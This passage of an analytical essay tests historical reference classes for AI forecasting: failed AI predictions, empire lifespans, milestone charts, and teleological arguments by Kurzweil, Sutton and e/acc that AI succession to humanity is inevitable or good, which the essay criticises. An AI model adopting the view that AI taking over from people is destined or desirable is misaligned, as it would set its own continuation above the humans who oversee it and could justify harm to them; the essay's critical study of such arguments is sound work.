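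Disasters that leave survivors are a fairer test of people who predict disaster. Between the wars, British politicians warned that bombers would destroy cities and that European civilisation would not survive. They were right about the bombing but greatly exaggerated the harm it would do. The Second World War killed around 7% of Europe's population, by Palladium's estimate about the same share as the Thirty Years' War in the seventeenth century, and within about a decade Hiroshima had more people than before the war. This is one case, but it is more informative than any number of failed predictions of extinction, because people could have observed either outcome.

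Predictions that nothing much will change have a poor record too. *Memetic Judo #1* gives the example of horses and mules in the United States, whose numbers fell steeply once engines could do their work. Until then, horses had remained useful through every new technology.

### Failed promises about AI

People who are enthusiastic about AI have false alarms of their own. The anonymous *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) collects them, with dates:

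| Forecaster | Year | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell | 1958 | A computer will be world chess champion within ten years |
| Herbert Simon | 1965 | Machines will be able to do any human work within twenty years |
| I. J. Good | 1965 | More likely than not, someone will build an ultraintelligent machine before 2000 |
| Marvin Minsky | 1970 | A machine will have average human intelligence in three to eight years |
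| Hans Moravec | 1988 | Computers will have humanlike abilities by around 2010 |

The list is a fair warning against trusting eminent researchers who name a date. It can't provide a base rate, because it includes only incorrect predictions. It also groups different kinds of error together. Simon and Newell were right that a computer would become chess champion, but it took 39 years, until 1997, instead of the ten they predicted. A single outcome can't refute Good's forecast, which gave only a probability above one half. A complete record would also include forecasts that were too cautious, such as Cotra's in January 2026.

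The failed promises, like the years of failed attempts, are some reason to doubt that AGI will arrive soon, but they are not evidence about what it would do once it arrived.

### Cowen's wider frame

The economist Tyler Cowen drew a different lesson from history, that nobody can foresee the effects of a radical change. Cowen (2023), in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, begins by rejecting a narrow frame. Most living Americans have known only a period in which their country dominated much of the world and technology did not change radically. Cowen thinks that they mistake this for normal. His argument then has these steps:

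1. AI is a truly radical change, like the printing press, fossil fuels or fire.
2. Nobody at the beginning of those changes could predict their longer-term effects.
3. Nobody can predict the longer-term effects of AI either, so every specific scenario is unlikely, including extinction.
4. The period of stability will end with or without AI, so there is no option of staying put.
5. AI offers great benefits, including help with other existential risks, so people should go ahead.

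Cowen acknowledges that radical change is painful. He connects the printing press with the wars of religion and the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao, but says that anyone redoing history would still choose to have the press. He also supports AI safety work and has funded some.

The first two steps are persuasive. Someone who looks back 600 years should expect more upheaval than someone who looks back 60. But Cowen's examples are all changes that humanity survived, as any example must be. It is also hard to see how he can expect the good to considerably outweigh the bad if, as he argues, nobody can predict what AI will do.

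The blogger Scott Alexander called Cowen's argument a "safe uncertainty fallacy", the inference that because we have no idea what will happen, everything will be fine. Alexander's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* gives the example of an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. People would have no idea what to expect, and they wouldn't find that reassuring. Alexander tried three ways of making sense of Cowen's third step.

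On the first reading, inventions have hardly ever threatened humanity's existence, so only a strong argument should move us from a very low base rate. Alexander replies that none of a hundred major inventions since farming began killed everyone, but all of the dozen or so human species that gave rise to a more intelligent one are gone. The species record is less certain, since nobody knows that the successor wiped out its predecessor each time. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say only that our own lineage likely drove some hominin species extinct. Still, Cowen gives no reason to prefer inventions as the reference class.

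The second reading is that extinction is unlikely because it is only one of many possible futures. This reasoning works only if all the possibilities are equally likely, and there is no reason to think that they are. The aliens might be scientists, traders, missionaries or dead. If someone lists a hundred possibilities and the aliens kill us in only one, counting them equally puts the risk at 1%. Listing another hundred harmless ones would cut the estimate to 0.5% without making anyone safer.

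On the third reading, an unproven danger counts as zero risk. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that it spread between people. There was none because nobody had yet studied the question.

Alexander put the risk of human extinction from AI at 33%, and asked Cowen to replace the phrase "distant possibility" with a number. His criticism is stronger than his own rule for complete ignorance, which is to give any statement a probability of 50%. The rule treats "true" and "false" as equally likely, although he objects when someone treats a hundred possibilities that way. If a person with no information considers three futures, in which humanity dies out, declines or flourishes, the same reasoning could equally give extinction a probability of one third. Ignorance doesn't justify either 1% or 50%, so a forecaster needs evidence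 about AI to choose between them.

Cowen's claim that standing still is impossible would matter even if his third step failed. But people who can't stand still can sometimes choose how fast to move, and if a technology's effects are unforeseeable, moving more slowly gives them more time to notice those effects. Cowen answered that international cooperation was not available and that waiting would let China take the lead. The history of the printing press can't confirm that answer, because it was a judgment about the politics of 2023.

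## What the lifespans of past civilisations can tell us

*Homo sapiens* has survived for at least 200,000 years, but few states have lasted a thousand. Some writers warn that because civilisations usually fall, today's probably will too. To quantify this argument, researchers have listed past states and how long each one lasted.

### How long empires lasted

Samuel Arbesman's *The Life-Spans of Empires* (2011) covers 41 empires from 3000 BC to AD 600, using dates that the political scientist Rein Taagepera collected in the 1970s. Ciliberti's *On the Life Cycle of Empires* (2025) gives Arbesman's mean lifespan as about 220 years. Many empires ended young and a few lasted very long, roughly following the exponential distribution that a constant hazard rate produces. An empire that had stood for two centuries was therefore about as likely to end in the next year as a new one.

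When the hazard rate is constant, it equals one divided by the mean lifespan. A mean of 220 years gives 1/220, or about 0.45% a year. The chance that an empire ends within a century is 1 − *e*^(−100/220), or about 37%.

Ciliberti repeated the exercise with 168 empires from the last five thousand years. They lasted 298 years on average, and their lifespans again followed a close to exponential distribution. Luke Kemp, who studies societal collapse at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, published a list of ancient civilisations in 2019 with an average lifespan of 336 years, according to *The Lifespans of Ancient Civilizations*. Kemp's book *Goliath's Curse* (2025) estimates a lifespan of only 155 years for the largest empires, according to a review in Peace Magazine, *Goliath's Curse* (2026).

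| List | Mean lifespan | Chance of ending within a century, if the hazard rate is constant |
|---|---|---|
| Kemp's largest empires | 155 years | 48% |
| Arbesman's 41 empires | 220 years | 37% |
| Ciliberti's 168 empires | 298 years | 29% |
| Kemp's ancient civilisations | 336 years | 26% |

Arbesman's list and Kemp's 2019 list cover the same centuries, but Kemp's average lifespan of 336 years is about 50% longer. According to P2P Foundation's *Duration of Civilizations*, Kemp counted societies with agriculture, multiple cities, military dominance in their region and a continuous political structure. Kush and Aksum in Africa and the Olmecs in Mexico were among the longest-lived, each lasting a thousand years or more. Taagepera's data, which Arbesman used, are mainly about Eurasia, so part of the difference probably comes from Kemp's list covering more of the world. *Contact Inequality* (2020),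 a paper about the likely age of alien civilisations, fits an exponential curve with the same mean to human civilisations, but warns that the sample is unrepresentative and biased.

### What counts as an end

In a 2019 essay reprinted in Friedemann's *Part 1. How long do civilizations last?*, Kemp defined collapse as "a rapid and enduring loss of population, identity and socio-economic complexity". According to *The risk of climate ruin*, the archaeologist Joseph Tainter defined it without reference to population, as a society's rapid loss of a significant part of its social and political complexity.

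Lists of lifespans include much milder events, some of which many farmers would hardly have noticed. Kemp later compiled start and end dates for more than 440 states. In *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (Kemp, 2024), an "end" can be the breakdown of a whole society, but also Rome's change from republic to empire, or a coup that brought a new dynasty to power in China.

Historians also disagree about dates. *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (Kemp, BBC, 2025) gives three possible end dates for the eastern Roman Empire: 1453, when Constantinople fell; 1204, when crusaders sacked the city; and the seventh century, when the empire lost much of its territory. Other accounts stop in 476, when the last emperor in Italy lost his throne. Counted from 27 BC, Rome lasted 502 years if it ended in 476 and 1,479 if it ended in 1453. In a list of 41 empires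 with a mean lifespan of 220 years, replacing 502 with 1,479 raises the mean to 244 and lowers the chance of an empire ending within a century from 37% to 34%. In a list of 168, the same change adds only six years to the mean.

How one counts China makes a much bigger difference. Kemp cites a study of 22 Chinese dynasties between 221 BC and AD 1912. If they had ruled one after another, they would have lasted 97 years on average, which implies a 64% chance of ending within a century. Some overlapped, so the true average is longer. A historian who sees a single Chinese civilisation that ended in 1912 counts one ending in 2,132 years, which implies a chance of about 5%. One who thinks this civilisation still exists counts no endings. In Ciliberti's data, Rome and Byzantium are one empire, but every Chinese dynasty is a separate one.

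### Do states become more fragile with age?

In *The vulnerability of aging states*, Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023) challenged the idea of a constant hazard rate. They applied survival analysis, a method for studying deaths and mechanical failures, to premodern states. According to a BBC article by Kemp, who was on the team, they used 324 states from MOROS, from 2000 BC to AD 1800, and 291 from a separate databank called Seshat. In both, a state's risk of ending rose for about two centuries and then levelled off. The pattern remained when they left out dynasties, which often fall apart over who should inherit the throne.

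This is more striking because differences between states would, on their own, make the average risk fall with age. Suppose half of all new states have a yearly risk of ending of 1% and the other half 0.25%, for an average of 0.63%. After 200 years most of the fragile states have gone, and the average risk among the survivors is 0.39%, although no state has become sturdier. If real states differ like this, ageing must raise risk enough to outweigh that fall.

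But gaps in the record could create a false appearance of ageing. Suppose the true risk is constant and the mean lifespan is 220 years, but half of the states that lasted less than 50 years left no trace. The surviving record would show a risk of about 0.24% a year for the first 50 years and 0.45% after that, with a mean lifespan of 242 years. One of Kemp's criteria for MOROS could have a similar effect. He looked for institutions that could function without a charismatic ruler, which tends to exclude states that fell apart when their founder died. Missing cases could explain a rise in risk over the first few decades more easily than one that lasts two centuries.

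Archaeology provides some separate support for ageing. Kemp's article describes the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American south-west, which both went through repeated crises. Shortly before a collapse, both populations recovered more slowly from shocks such as droughts.

According to Kemp, the lifespans of Chinese dynasties, by contrast, followed a power law, meaning that a dynasty's risk of ending fell as it aged. *Theories and Models* describes a general version of this idea, in which each year a civilisation survives adds to its life expectancy.

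A forecaster who accepts the result of Scheffer and colleagues still has to decide how old today's civilisation is. If it began with the industrial revolution, it is well over two centuries old and its risk has levelled off. If it began with the international order of 1945, it is 81 years old and its risk is still rising. If it began with farming, it is far older than any state in the data.

### The societies that left little behind

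Historians know most about societies that left written records and stone buildings. In *Humanity's Endgame*, Wismayer recounts that when he toured the British Museum with Kemp, they noticed only one relic of ordinary life on the upper floors, a wooden yoke from Cambridgeshire, among the palace carvings and royal statues. Small, short-lived societies without writing are much easier to miss than empires, and this survivorship bias makes the average lifespan look too long. Listing only fallen states makes it look too short, because it leaves out states that still exist.

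Uncertain dates also exclude some well-documented societies. Kemp left 30 societies out of MOROS, including the Maya and Minoan Crete, because their dates were too uncertain or they might not have been states. He also excluded Elam, in what is now Iran, which Ciliberti counts as lasting about 2,000 years. Removing Elam and the other empire that lasted about as long lowers Ciliberti's mean lifespan from 298 years to 277.

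Choosing cases by their outcome is worse. *A Generalized Gompertz Law for the Rise and Fall of Empires* (Roman, Jayakumar and Wiesner, 2026) fits one curve of rise, peak and decline to 14 empires, and attributes the decline to the growing burden of administration. But all 14 had declined, so the fit can't show how often empires do. For China, the paper follows the Republic's government to Taiwan after 1949, so the territory it records shrinks to the size of an island, even though the mainland continued under another government. It also smooths out some sudden losses as probable quirks of record-keeping, including Portugal's loss of 90% of its territory between 1820 and 1822, although Brazil did become independent in 1822. In Ciliberti's larger sample, empires that lasted less than three centuries typically showed no decline and ended suddenly at about their greatest size.

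### What happens to the people

The 37% figure is therefore the chance that one empire loses its government, its independence or its ruling family, not the chance of an existential catastrophe. Most people usually survive such a loss. Taagepera observed that new states with other names and identities tend to replace fallen empires. These new states often keep much of what their predecessors knew, and people still read Roman literature.

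Kemp argues that many people were better off after a collapse. Wismayer reports that, by Kemp's account, people in the western Roman Empire were eight centimetres shorter than they would have been had earlier trends continued, and Mediterranean people began to grow taller again only after Rome declined. Written sources give a darker picture, but *The people's history of collapse* points out that they come from the rulers and literate classes, who had the most to lose. Kemp's favourite example is an Egyptian lament about the fall of the Old Kingdom in which, he says, the writer spends more time worrying about poor people becoming richer than about cannibalism or civil war.

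His modern example is weaker. He told Wismayer that maternal deaths in Somalia fell by 30% and extreme poverty by 20% in the decade after the government collapsed in 1991. Those figures don't show what would have happened under a working government, and Somalis could still trade with, and receive aid from, countries that had one.

Outsiders mattered in ancient recoveries too. Mycenaean Greece lost its government, monumental buildings and writing, and its population fell. The Greeks later regained writing by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, who had kept theirs. Recoveries like this appear in the record because somebody was left to help or take over, so they are poor evidence about a collapse that happens everywhere at once.

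### A world with no neighbours

Suppose the world contains ten civilisations, and each has a 37% chance of ending within a century. If their fates are independent, the chance that all ten end in the same century is less than 1 in 20,000. If they are so closely connected that when one ends, they all do, the chance is 37%. Single empires would have the same lifespans in both cases, so we can't use those lifespans to work out which case applies to us.

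*Goliath's Curse* argues that we are moving towards the connected one. Kemp calls states "Goliaths" because they are large and violent but surprisingly fragile, and he describes the modern world as a single global Goliath. In *Remember David*, a largely favourable review, Smaje (2026) endorses Kemp's argument that collapses have become much rarer while the risk of a global one has grown. Peace Magazine reports that 50 of the 202 states that existed in 1816 have since disappeared. At a constant rate, that is about 13% a century, well below any figure in the table of older empires.

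The review also reports Kemp's estimate that the chance of global collapse before 2100 is between 20% and 50%. Treating the whole world as one more empire on Arbesman's list gives 29%, which is within that range. This agreement doesn't confirm the estimate, because a connected world economy is a reference class with one member. Conquest by foreign rivals is a common way for empires to end, but the world economy has no foreign rivals, and it has no neighbours to rescue it either.

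The closest precedent is the network of Bronze Age states around the eastern Mediterranean, which collapsed around 1177 BC. Kemp, in an essay that Brewminate reprints, argues that connections between economies can absorb shocks up to some tipping point but spread them beyond it. Nobody knows where that point is for the modern economy, and even the Bronze Age collapse was regional.

Kemp's main explanation for past collapses is inequality. As elites take more of a society's wealth and fight over it, he argues, people lose the will to cooperate when a drought or an invasion comes. Wismayer reports that signs of rising inequality, such as larger houses and richer graves for the elite, came before almost every decline. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because inequality may rise just as often in states that aren't about to fall. Kemp needs to compare states that fell with equally old states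 that didn't. According to the Peace Magazine review, he exaggerates the harm inequality does, and The Irish Times' *Goliath's Curse* (2025) describes the book as impressive but occasionally overconfident.

### Which lessons carry over to AI

Kemp's account of how states gain power may be more useful for thinking about AI than his figures on how long they last. He names three conditions that help a few people dominate the rest: resources that are easy to seize, weapons that a few can monopolise, and land that people can't easily leave. Grain, bronze weapons and natural barriers once met these conditions. Wismayer reports that Kemp's modern examples include data, autonomous drones and mass surveillance. Kemp also warns of a "Silicon Goliath", a future in which advanced algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom. This could happen even if AI has no goals of its own, because people could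 use it to dominate others.

The comparison between data and grain relies on the theory that states arose because grain was easy to tax. Smaje objects that rulers managed for millennia by taxing land and people, without needing a crop that was easy to seize. Dense populations, which productive crops made possible, seem to Smaje a better explanation for states. If Smaje is right, we should be cautious about treating data as the new grain.

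A Silicon Goliath would also reverse the usual lesson of the lifespan data. For someone who fears permanent tyranny, it is good news that empires tend to fall within a few centuries. But past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could desert or rebel. If AI could replace those people, this record would be much less reassuring. We can't tell from the lifespans of past empires whether AI could do so, or whether AI systems would stay under their owners' control.

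## Accounts of history that give progress a direction

The lifespans of empires don't suggest that history has a direction, but some of the best-known writing about AI relies on the idea that it does. In this writing, stars, life, people and machines form a single ascent, and AI is the next step. Such accounts, in which history moves towards an end or in a set direction, are called teleological. Anyone who accepts one can forecast that AI will take over without studying any AI systems.

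The history of computing shows how a teleological claim differs from more modest ones. The fall in the price of computing over the past century is a trend, a record of what happened. The causal mechanism behind it is that engineers use computers to design better ones, and sales pay for more research. A law would state what always happens under given conditions, as physics does for a dropped cup. The teleological claim is that history was heading towards thinking machines all along. People may use a graph of falling prices to support any of these claims, but it is direct evidence only for the trend.

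### Lines drawn through the past

Butterfield (1931), in *The Whig Interpretation of History*, described how historians see a direction that isn't there. He criticized those who told English history as progress towards liberty, led by Protestants and the Whig party. Such a historian starts from something people value today, looks for past figures who resemble it, and leaves out the rest. This produces a line from Martin Luther to modern freedom, which Butterfield called a "mental trick" that the historian later mistakes for a line of causes. Luther might have achieved little if his movement hadn't suited the ambitions of princes. The modern world came out of a clash between Protestants and Catholics that often produced results neither side wanted.

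Butterfield objected to people who assume progress when they arrange the facts and then present the arrangement as evidence of progress. He didn't deny that progress happens.

The philosopher Karl Popper made a different objection in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), which Farnam Street's *The Central Mistake of Historicism* quotes at length. He argued that historicists treat trends as unconditional, when in fact a trend depends on conditions and may stop when they end. Similarly, to explain why a thread broke, we need both a law (threads of this kind break under more than one pound) and a condition (somebody hung two pounds on it). Marx saw a trend towards the accumulation of factories and machines, but it would be unlikely to continue in a rapidly shrinking population. Popper's remedy was to keep trying to imagine conditions under which a favourite trend would disappear.

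He also thought that nobody could establish a law of history from the one history we have, just as nobody who had watched only one caterpillar, however carefully, could predict that it would turn into a butterfly.

In McDonough's summary, Popper later added the argument that nobody can predict the course of history, because it depends partly on what people learn, and nobody can know today what people will first learn tomorrow. McDonough thinks this refutes only certain forms of the view that history has laws. The argument is also weaker against AI forecasts than it looks, because someone can have good reason to expect a discovery without being able to make it. As *Can we predict the future course of history?* points out, Popper still allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

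### Four accounts in which AI comes next

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), the inventor Ray Kurzweil treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that progress speeds up because each stage produces better methods, which people or organisms use to create the next stage, and because success attracts more resources. When one method reaches its limits, another replaces it. Kurzweil estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. A fixed doubling time of ten years gives just under 15,000, but he also expected the doublings to come faster.

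Kurzweil's claim that a new kind of computing hardware takes over when the old one reaches its limits is partly a causal mechanism, and people can test it. He counted five kinds, from mechanical calculators to integrated circuits, so one kind had replaced another four times. Laplace's rule of succession gives a 5 in 6 chance that the next replacement succeeds, but only an even chance that the next five all do. Other technologies have run out of replacements. Passenger travel got faster as people moved from horses to trains to jets, but airlines fly no faster now than in the 1970s.

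*Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) objects that Kurzweil uses his law to present the Singularity, his name for an explosion of progress around 2045, as inevitable. Kurzweil also forecasts that AI will be able to do everything a human can by 2029, a date that looks much more plausible now than when he first gave it. A correct forecast would support his reading of the trend in computing, but it wouldn't show that evolution was bound to lead to such AI.

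Kurzweil expects people to merge with their machines, so that civilisation remains human. In *Mind Children* (1988), the roboticist Hans Moravec instead expected our "artificial progeny" to take over from the human race. He compared people to ageing parents who fade away while their children seek their own fortunes.

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, offers the most explicit argument. He told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that succession to AI, or to people enhanced by AI, is inevitable for these reasons:

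1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton places this in a history of the universe with four great stages: stars, planets, life, and now designed things. He contrasts plants, animals and people, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work, with intelligent machines, which their designers understand and can change at will. That contrast fits present AI badly, since developers train large models without understanding much of what goes on inside them.

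Effective accelerationism, or e/acc, is an online movement whose pseudonymous founders, Beff Jezos and bayeslord (2022), argue from physics in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. They start from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of dissipative adaptation, which holds that matter driven by an outside energy source can settle into forms that absorb that energy well and release it as heat. They infer that the universe favours life, then intelligence, then markets and machines that capture ever more energy. They aim to follow the "will of the universe" and have no particular allegiance to biological life.

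### From rising complexity to acceptance

These writers differ, but a common argument runs through much of what they say:

1. Complexity has risen over the history of the universe, of life or of technology.
2. It will go on rising.
3. AI is the next stage.
4. AI will therefore inevitably take over from people.
5. The takeover is therefore good, or people shouldn't resist it.

The first step is true of the most complex things in existence, though bacteria still vastly outnumber animals. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould argued that this pattern needs no drive towards complexity. Life began about as simple as it could be. Even if later species were as likely to become simpler as more complex, the simplest ones could change only by becoming more complex, and the most complex species would still grow more complex over time.

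To conclude from a past rise that the rise will continue, someone has to assume that whatever produced it will continue too. The e/acc writers say that thermodynamics guarantees this. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation*, a LessWrong post, replies that Jeremy England's theory covers systems that receive energy from outside, and as far as anyone knows, the universe as a whole doesn't. Life also produces only a small share of the universe's entropy, the physical measure of disorder that e/acc expects life to maximise. By the post's estimate, a civilisation that used all the energy of the Milky Way would prevent more entropy by stopping two black holes from merging than it would produce in trillions of years. England warned in 2015 that the most likely result of the process his theory describes is sometimes "a pile of broken shards".

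The third step leaves open who would be in charge. Kurzweil's merged humans, Sutton's enhanced people and a civilisation that keeps powerful AI as a tool would all be more complex than ours, so complexity alone doesn't favour a future in which AI rules.

The fourth step needs the premise that nobody will be able and willing to stop the takeover. Sutton supplies it by pointing to the lack of a world government, which makes his argument better than an appeal to cosmic stages. But governments have sometimes agreed on limits without agreeing on how to run the world, as they did with chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Sutton calls all four premises "clear and sure to happen". A listener who gives each premise 90%, assuming the ones before it are true, should give the conclusion only 66%. Sutton also sets no date, and a takeover in 20 years is a very different prospect from one in 2,000 years.

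The fifth step fails even if all the earlier steps are true, because whether something will happen doesn't determine whether it is good. In the abstract of his talk *The future of AI*, Sutton describes AI as the universe's inevitable next step, "in which case it should be embraced". A reader of the e/acc notes answered this kind of reasoning with the example of a doctor who won't treat a woman's cancer because the universe wills that the nutrients in her body should feed newer living things. People sensibly go to the doctor even though death is inevitable.

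The claim that an AI takeover is inevitable also fits badly with a call to action. If AI were certain to take over at a fixed time whatever anyone did, nobody could speed it up. The e/acc writers urge people to accelerate because they think choices make a difference, and if they do, people can also choose to slow down.

Sutton also makes a moral argument, separate from the claim about inevitability. He told Patel that the present state of the world is "pretty bad" and that he is therefore open to change. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge*, he expects superintelligent AI to be an "unalloyed good", though he told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports his view that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical. Someone could accept that view and conclude that companies shouldn't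 build such systems.

Popper thought that beliefs about historical destiny were dangerous as well as mistaken. *Notes on the Problem of Historical Laws* (Marcuse, 1959) begins with the dedication of Popper's book to the victims of the fascist and communist belief in "Inexorable Laws of Historical Destiny". People who think an outcome is certain can more easily excuse the harm done on the way to it.

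### How to make a milestone chart

Much of the numerical evidence for accelerating progress comes from lists of milestones. Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) includes a chart of 27 events, from the origin of the Milky Way to the internet, that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled. The gaps between the events get shorter toward the present.

Korotayev (2025), in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective*, worked out the formula behind the chart. He divided one by the number of years from each milestone to the next, which gives a rate of milestones per year, and found that this rate closely follows:

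rate = 2.054/(2029 − year)

The formula gives about one milestone a century in 1829, 200 years before the end of the curve, and about one a millennium 2,000 years before the end. It accounts for 99.9% of the variation in the rates, compared with 28% for an exponential curve. The curve is superexponential and becomes infinite in 2029, although Kurzweil had called the acceleration exponential.

The fit is impressive only if the milestones are a fair sample of what happened. Korotayev writes that he had serious doubts about their selection, dates and descriptions. For example, Modis dates the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs to 54.6 million years ago instead of 66 million. One milestone combines the structure of DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy, the Second World War, the Cold War and Sputnik, while another is the first orangutan. Modis later criticized Kurzweil's use of such lists, objecting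 in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that choosing milestones is subjective and that natural growth eventually levels off.

The way someone selects milestones could produce the same curve. Suppose a person picks three milestones from between 10 billion and 1 billion years ago, three from between 1 billion and 100 million years ago, and so on down to ten years ago, which makes 27 milestones in nine spans. Each span is a tenth as long as the one before, so the milestones seem to come ten times as fast, although only how closely the person is looking has changed. The rate is roughly a constant divided by the time left until the year of writing, so the curve becomes infinite close to that year. Modis's list has between two and four milestones in each of those nine spans, plus one from five years before he wrote.

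People know more about recent events and tend to find them more important, so they would naturally list more of them. Some of the acceleration is surely real, since technology changed more between 1800 and 2000 than in most earlier 200-year periods. But a list made this way would look much the same even if nothing had sped up.

The 99.9% figure is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the rates on the chart vary by a factor of hundreds of millions and Korotayev fitted them on a logarithmic scale. Even if every rate were too high or too low by a factor of two, the formula would still account for about 98% of the variation.

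A second list, by the Russian physicist Alexander Panov, persuaded Korotayev to take the pattern seriously. Panov worked independently of Modis and used entirely different sources, yet the formula that best fits his 20 milestones is nearly the same as the one for Modis's and becomes infinite in 2027. This is good evidence that Modis didn't invent the pattern. But both lists follow our own ancestry, from early life through mammals and apes to writing and industry, so both men could have selected events from the same point of view, as Butterfield's historian does.

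Korotayev also mentions earlier attempts to calculate when the acceleration of history would reach its limit:

| Calculation | Published | Date of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Henry Adams, by two methods | 1909 | 1921 or 2025 |
| Sergey Grinchenko | 2001 | 1981 |
| Alexander Panov | 2005 | 2004 |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | 2025 | 2027 |
| Korotayev, from Modis's list | 2025 | 2029 |

Panov and Korotayev got dates 23 years apart from the same list by using different methods.

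Korotayev reads the end of the curve as a sign that acceleration is giving way to a long slowdown, which he thinks began some decades ago, so he doesn't expect an explosion in 2029. His best evidence is that world population followed a similar curve for centuries and left it in the early 1970s. Modis puts the turning point for complexity around 2000. Kurzweil and Korotayev can draw opposite conclusions from the same milestones because the milestones end where their forecasts begin. To choose between them, we need to know what drives technological progress and whether that will last. Population growth slowed because people had fewer children, and no equally clear cause would slow AI. Measurements of AI progress in 2026 don't yet show a slowdown.

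### Are AI systems our descendants?

Robin Hanson, who expects the economy to jump to a faster mode of growth, makes a subtler case against resisting change, one that doesn't require history to have a direction. He argues that over many generations, descendants always come to differ from their ancestors. Medieval Europeans would have found many modern values appalling, and we would probably feel the same about the values of people a thousand years from now. If AI systems are also descendants of our civilisation, fear of their strange values is mostly fear of the future, a claim he makes in the title of his post *AI fear is mostly fear of future*. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he attributes the rest of the fear partly to prejudice against metal minds.

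The argument is useful against anyone who wants people in the distant future to share today's values, since that was never likely. It is less successful against people who fear that AI will kill them. A reader of Hanson's post replied that he and his friends generally welcome new technology but worry about AI for specific reasons. Hanson asks such people how sure they are that human descendants would be far less likely than AI to kill earlier generations, even if culture changed much faster. History gives some reason for confidence, because in about 8,000 generations of *Homo sapiens*, the young have never exterminated everyone older. Hanson could fairly point out that change was slow for most of that time, but unlike AI systems, children also depend on their parents and grow up among them.

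Speed also matters because values that shift over 400 generations, roughly the time since farming began, let each generation teach the next and argue with it. If AI brought a comparable shift in ten years, it would happen to people who were already alive and had made plans. Hanson thinks sudden leaps are unlikely. *What are reasonable AI fears*, an EA Forum post, quotes his claim that very uneven advances, technologies that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for long are each quite rare. A commenter answered that the first two probably occur together, because an AI that could improve itself would also advance quickly. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 0.1%. If the first two always occur together, it is 1%.

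Sutton told Patel that change should be voluntary, not imposed on people, so consent is a problem for him by his own standard. Clark (2023) reports in *Import AI 340* that Sutton expects humanity could arrange a "comfortable retirement" if it manages the transition carefully. But retirees normally choose when to retire, and they can complain if their pension isn't paid. Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do for their children without planning their careers. He also pointed out that being human doesn't guarantee good values, since the Nazis were human.

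People may also doubt that anything they value would continue. If AI systems had no experiences, a universe full of them might contain intelligence but no happiness. The e/acc notes dismiss this worry on the grounds that unconscious intelligence would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence, and nobody knows whether consciousness makes a system more competitive. Calling AI a descendant doesn't resolve these doubts. One reply in *Alignment and succession*, a LessWrong discussion, is that people may protect themselves and their families without having to justify it from the point of view of the universe.

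### The decline of war as a test

Hopeful trends outside technology raise the same questions. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued that violence has declined over centuries, and that the decades since 1945 have been unusually free of war between great powers. He attributed the decline to causes such as stronger states and more trade, and said that it might not continue. His account is therefore not teleological, although a reader could easily interpret his graphs that way.

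The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested whether the peace since 1945 is long enough to show that the underlying risk of war has changed. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (2018) examined 95 interstate wars that began between 1823 and 2003. Large wars are rare and irregular, so long quiet periods will occur even if the underlying risk stays the same. Clauset found that the peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before statisticians could confidently distinguish it from such a quiet period.

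A rough calculation shows why it takes so long. Of the 24 deadliest wars in the data, 19 began before 1940 and five in the 64 years from 1940. If each war had been equally likely to begin in any year, there would be about a 10% chance of five or fewer beginning in those 64 years. The lull is even less surprising because the start date was chosen after seeing the data, and 1940 falls just after the outbreak of the deadliest war on record.

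This doesn't refute Pinker, because the record is too short to establish a lasting decline or to rule one out. If the rate of large wars had halved in 1940, a test on 24 wars would detect the change only about 40% of the time at the usual standard of significance. Pinker's case therefore depends on the causes he gives for the decline. Some of them could fail, and nuclear weapons may have made large wars rarer while making the next one far worse.

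### Stories in which disaster is destined

Pessimists can also treat a trend as inevitable. "Doomsday", a 1960 paper by von Foerster and his colleagues, extrapolated past growth to an infinite world population. A rounded version of their formula gives about 107 billion people for 2025, some 13 times the real figure. The curve had fitted past data extremely well, but the high birth rates it depended on didn't last.

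Fatalists about AI often argue that companies and countries are racing, that competition always defeats caution, and that catastrophe is therefore inevitable. Their main premise, that nobody can coordinate, is also Sutton's. A fatalist who lists arms races that ended in war but leaves out treaties that governments kept makes history seem to run in one direction, as Butterfield described. Popper's question also applies: under what conditions would the race slow down? It might slow if rivals reached an agreement they could verify, or if an accident frightened all of them.

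A warning can be confident without being fatalistic. The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, begins with a condition. They think companies would lose control of superintelligent AI built with anything like current methods, and they want governments to stop its development. They may be wrong about the danger, but their claim is about what a particular technology would do, and people could prevent the outcome by not building it.

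## Whether it is suspicious to think this century decisive

Someone can believe that this century will decide humanity's future without accepting any story of historical destiny. The philosopher Derek Parfit wrote in 2011 that "we live during the hinge of history", a dangerous period of a few centuries after which our descendants could spread through the galaxy. Many warnings about AI imply something similar. If AI could wipe people out, or let whoever controls it permanently set the world's values, the people alive when companies build it have more influence over the future than almost anyone else ever will.

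MacAskill (2020) argues in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* that we probably are not. He compares the present with all of history, past and future, which is the longest timescale a forecaster can choose.

### The argument from a long future

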